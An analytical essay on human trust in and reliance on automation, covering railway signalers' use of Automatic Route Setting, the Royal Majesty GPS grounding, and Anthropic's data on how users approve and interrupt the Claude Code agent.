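On parts of the British railway, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets train routes. It follows the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signalers watch it and step in when they think they should. They can switch it off, but more often they disable it on one stretch of track or set a route before ARS does. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signalers must predict this from experience.

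Researchers observed 21 signalers, all men who had used ARS for at least five years, at eight workstations in four signaling centers. They observed each workstation three times, always at the same time of day, for 90 minutes each time, noting every five seconds what the signaler was doing. The signalers also rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS", on a five-point scale, so the study measured trust separately from use.

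| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Quiet time (nothing to do with signaling) | 22% | 4% | 66% |

Signalers at the same workstation dealt with almost the same trains but spent their time very differently. Fixed habits don't explain all of the differences, since one man intervened far more on one day than on another, although his workstation was reportedly running smoothly both times.

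On average, the signalers neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted ARS. They all agreed that it performs well in normal conditions, but they strongly disagreed that it copes with disruption, and most thought it less competent than a signaler. Yet only one chose not to use it. Lee and Moray's rule is that people who trust themselves more than the machine tend to work by hand, but these signalers could leave routine trains to ARS and make only the decisions they expected it to get wrong. An experiment that only lets people switch a machine on or off cannot detect this partial reliance.

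The researchers compared the eight signalers who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more and found it more reliable and predictable. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought ARS was, although competence had explained trust best in Muir and Moray's experiments. The researchers propose that understanding may matter more than competence or reliability in real safety-critical systems.

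The data are too limited to support that ranking. Expressed as correlations, the differences between the groups are about .65 for the two statements about understanding and .60 for trust and reliability, too close to distinguish with only 13 people. Competence may have dropped out because the signalers largely agreed about it. The researchers also tested all 19 statements against three activities, making 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, but about three would be by chance, so some of the nine may not replicate.

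It is also unclear whether understanding ARS or intervening less came first. A signaler who knows what ARS will do has less need to step in as a precaution, but one who leaves it alone sees more of its decisions and may come to understand it better. The researchers count interventions as disuse, but a signaler who stops ARS from holding an express behind a slow freight train is using it well. Without knowing whether the interventions reduced delays, we can't tell whether the signalers who intervened most relied on ARS too little.

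Trust did not differ between the signalers who monitored most and those who monitored least, whereas Muir and Moray's participants monitored less when they trusted the automation more. This may be because monitoring covers different activities, or because watching is part of a signaler's job. Signalers sat up and watched closely when they expected to intervene, and sat back when they did not. None left his workstation for as long as three minutes, regardless of his opinion of ARS.

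### Distrust from lost information

Some paper mill operators in Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study rejected automatic controllers. Operators may reject even a controller that works well if automation has taken away the information they used to judge the process.

Suppose an operator works beside a pump and can hear when it is straining. The plant moves her to a control room, where a screen shows only the flow. The new controller runs the pump as well as she did, but she can no longer hear trouble coming. She may distrust the controller because she cannot tell whether it is working, even if she does not think it works badly. Making the controller more reliable would not let her hear the pump again, but a microphone beside the pump might.

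Gao and Lee's model does not cover this kind of distrust. In the model, a poor display makes an operator slower to correct her beliefs, but it does not lower her trust in a sound controller if she already believes it is sound. To cover this distrust, the model would have to represent how certain she is as well as what she believes.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, had enough information to discover that their navigation system had failed, but they did not use it. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

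The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the codes "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, but it was in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot kept treating the receiver's output as satellite data and so stopped correcting for wind and current. Over more than 33 hours, the ship drifted about 17 nautical miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

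The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal that the receiver was wrong. Because the plots were compulsory, their number is also no measure of how far the officers trusted the receiver. An alarm on the autopilot had a similar weakness. It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, which used the same heading and speed as the receiver, so the two agreed. A separate radio navigation receiver showed the true position when the ship ran aground. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

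The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Overreliance describes what the officers did. Saying that they trusted the automation too much explains their behavior only if there is evidence of their trust besides their failure to check, because otherwise "overtrust" just renames that failure.

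Some separate evidence of trust comes from the officers' testimony, which suggested that they considered GPS better than the ship's other ways of finding its position. It had worked well for years. The second officer did not see a buoy that he should have passed, but told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and was on track, and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He believed the GPS despite conflicting evidence, as someone who trusted it too much would. But he gave this explanation after the accident, when he had reason to make his false report sound sensible. Before the GPS failed, nobody had asked the officers how much they trusted it.

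Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell the voyage from the crew's point of view. They argue that listing what the officers should have done does not explain what they did. When the GPS had lost its signal before, for a few minutes at a time, the ship's position had jumped around on the radar map, usually setting off the autopilot's alarm. The officers had learned to expect these signs when the GPS was unreliable, and this time there were none. By coincidence, the chief officer also saw a buoy on the radar when and where he expected one. It was a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye.

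This explanation is better than "overtrust" because it identifies a specific mistaken belief, that a GPS failure would be obvious, and the source of that belief. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require lowering anyone's trust, which is to connect an external alarm. The receiver had a switch for one, but the installer had not connected an alarm to it. According to the NTSB, such an alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

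However, Lützhöft and Dekker go too far when they say that the crew overlooked no warnings because there were none. They mean that the second officer did not perceive anything as a warning. But lookouts told him about unexpected lights and, later, blue and white water ahead, and he did nothing. When the master reached the bridge minutes before the grounding, he switched on the second radar at a longer range and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. If any action counts as reasonable given what the person believed at the time, this approach cannot distinguish an understandable mistake from careless watchkeeping. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* makes the opposite complaint, that the NTSB concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic seamanship. That is unfair, because the NTSB criticized the officers' watchkeeping at length.

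One accident cannot show how much trust mattered, because investigators seldom study voyages on which nothing went wrong. If most officers with a good GPS receiver skip the cross-check, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have trusted theirs no more than other crews do. In a simulator study, researchers could ask crews to rate their trust in the GPS. They could then disconnect the antenna during a voyage, with a loud alarm for only half the crews, to see whether trust predicts who notices the failure and how much the alarm helps.

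### Handing work to AI agents

Records of software use cover uneventful work as well as failures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records to study Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed this setting, and users could interrupt it while it worked.

| Behavior | Newer users | Experienced users |
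|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns (unbroken stretches of work by the agent) that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", but it measured only behavior and did not ask users how much they trusted the agent. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. If automatic approval were a sign of trust and interruption a sign of distrust, these users would both trust the agent more and distrust it more.

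Anthropic offers the better explanation that experienced users supervise differently. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt to correct it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but they still let about nine turns in ten proceed without interruption.

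Many of the interruptions users make while an agent is working have little to do with distrust. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program. A user can take work back because she has information the agent lacks, even if she thinks highly of the agent.

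The rise in automatic approval also has several possible causes. New users start with manual approval and may need time to find the setting they prefer. The people who reach 750 sessions may also be unusual users who preferred automatic approval from the start. The figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to find out how much individuals change.

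Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because they trusted Claude more, or because it made fewer mistakes.

Anthropic has since changed the default on several of its plans to "auto mode", in which Claude can work without the user reviewing each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. They may do so because they trust the agent, out of habit, or because most requests are for safe, routine commands. After the change, more people will let the agent run without approving each action, even if nobody trusts it more. A company could separate the effect of the default from the effect of trust by changing the default for a random half of its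 users and asking everyone to rate their trust before and after.
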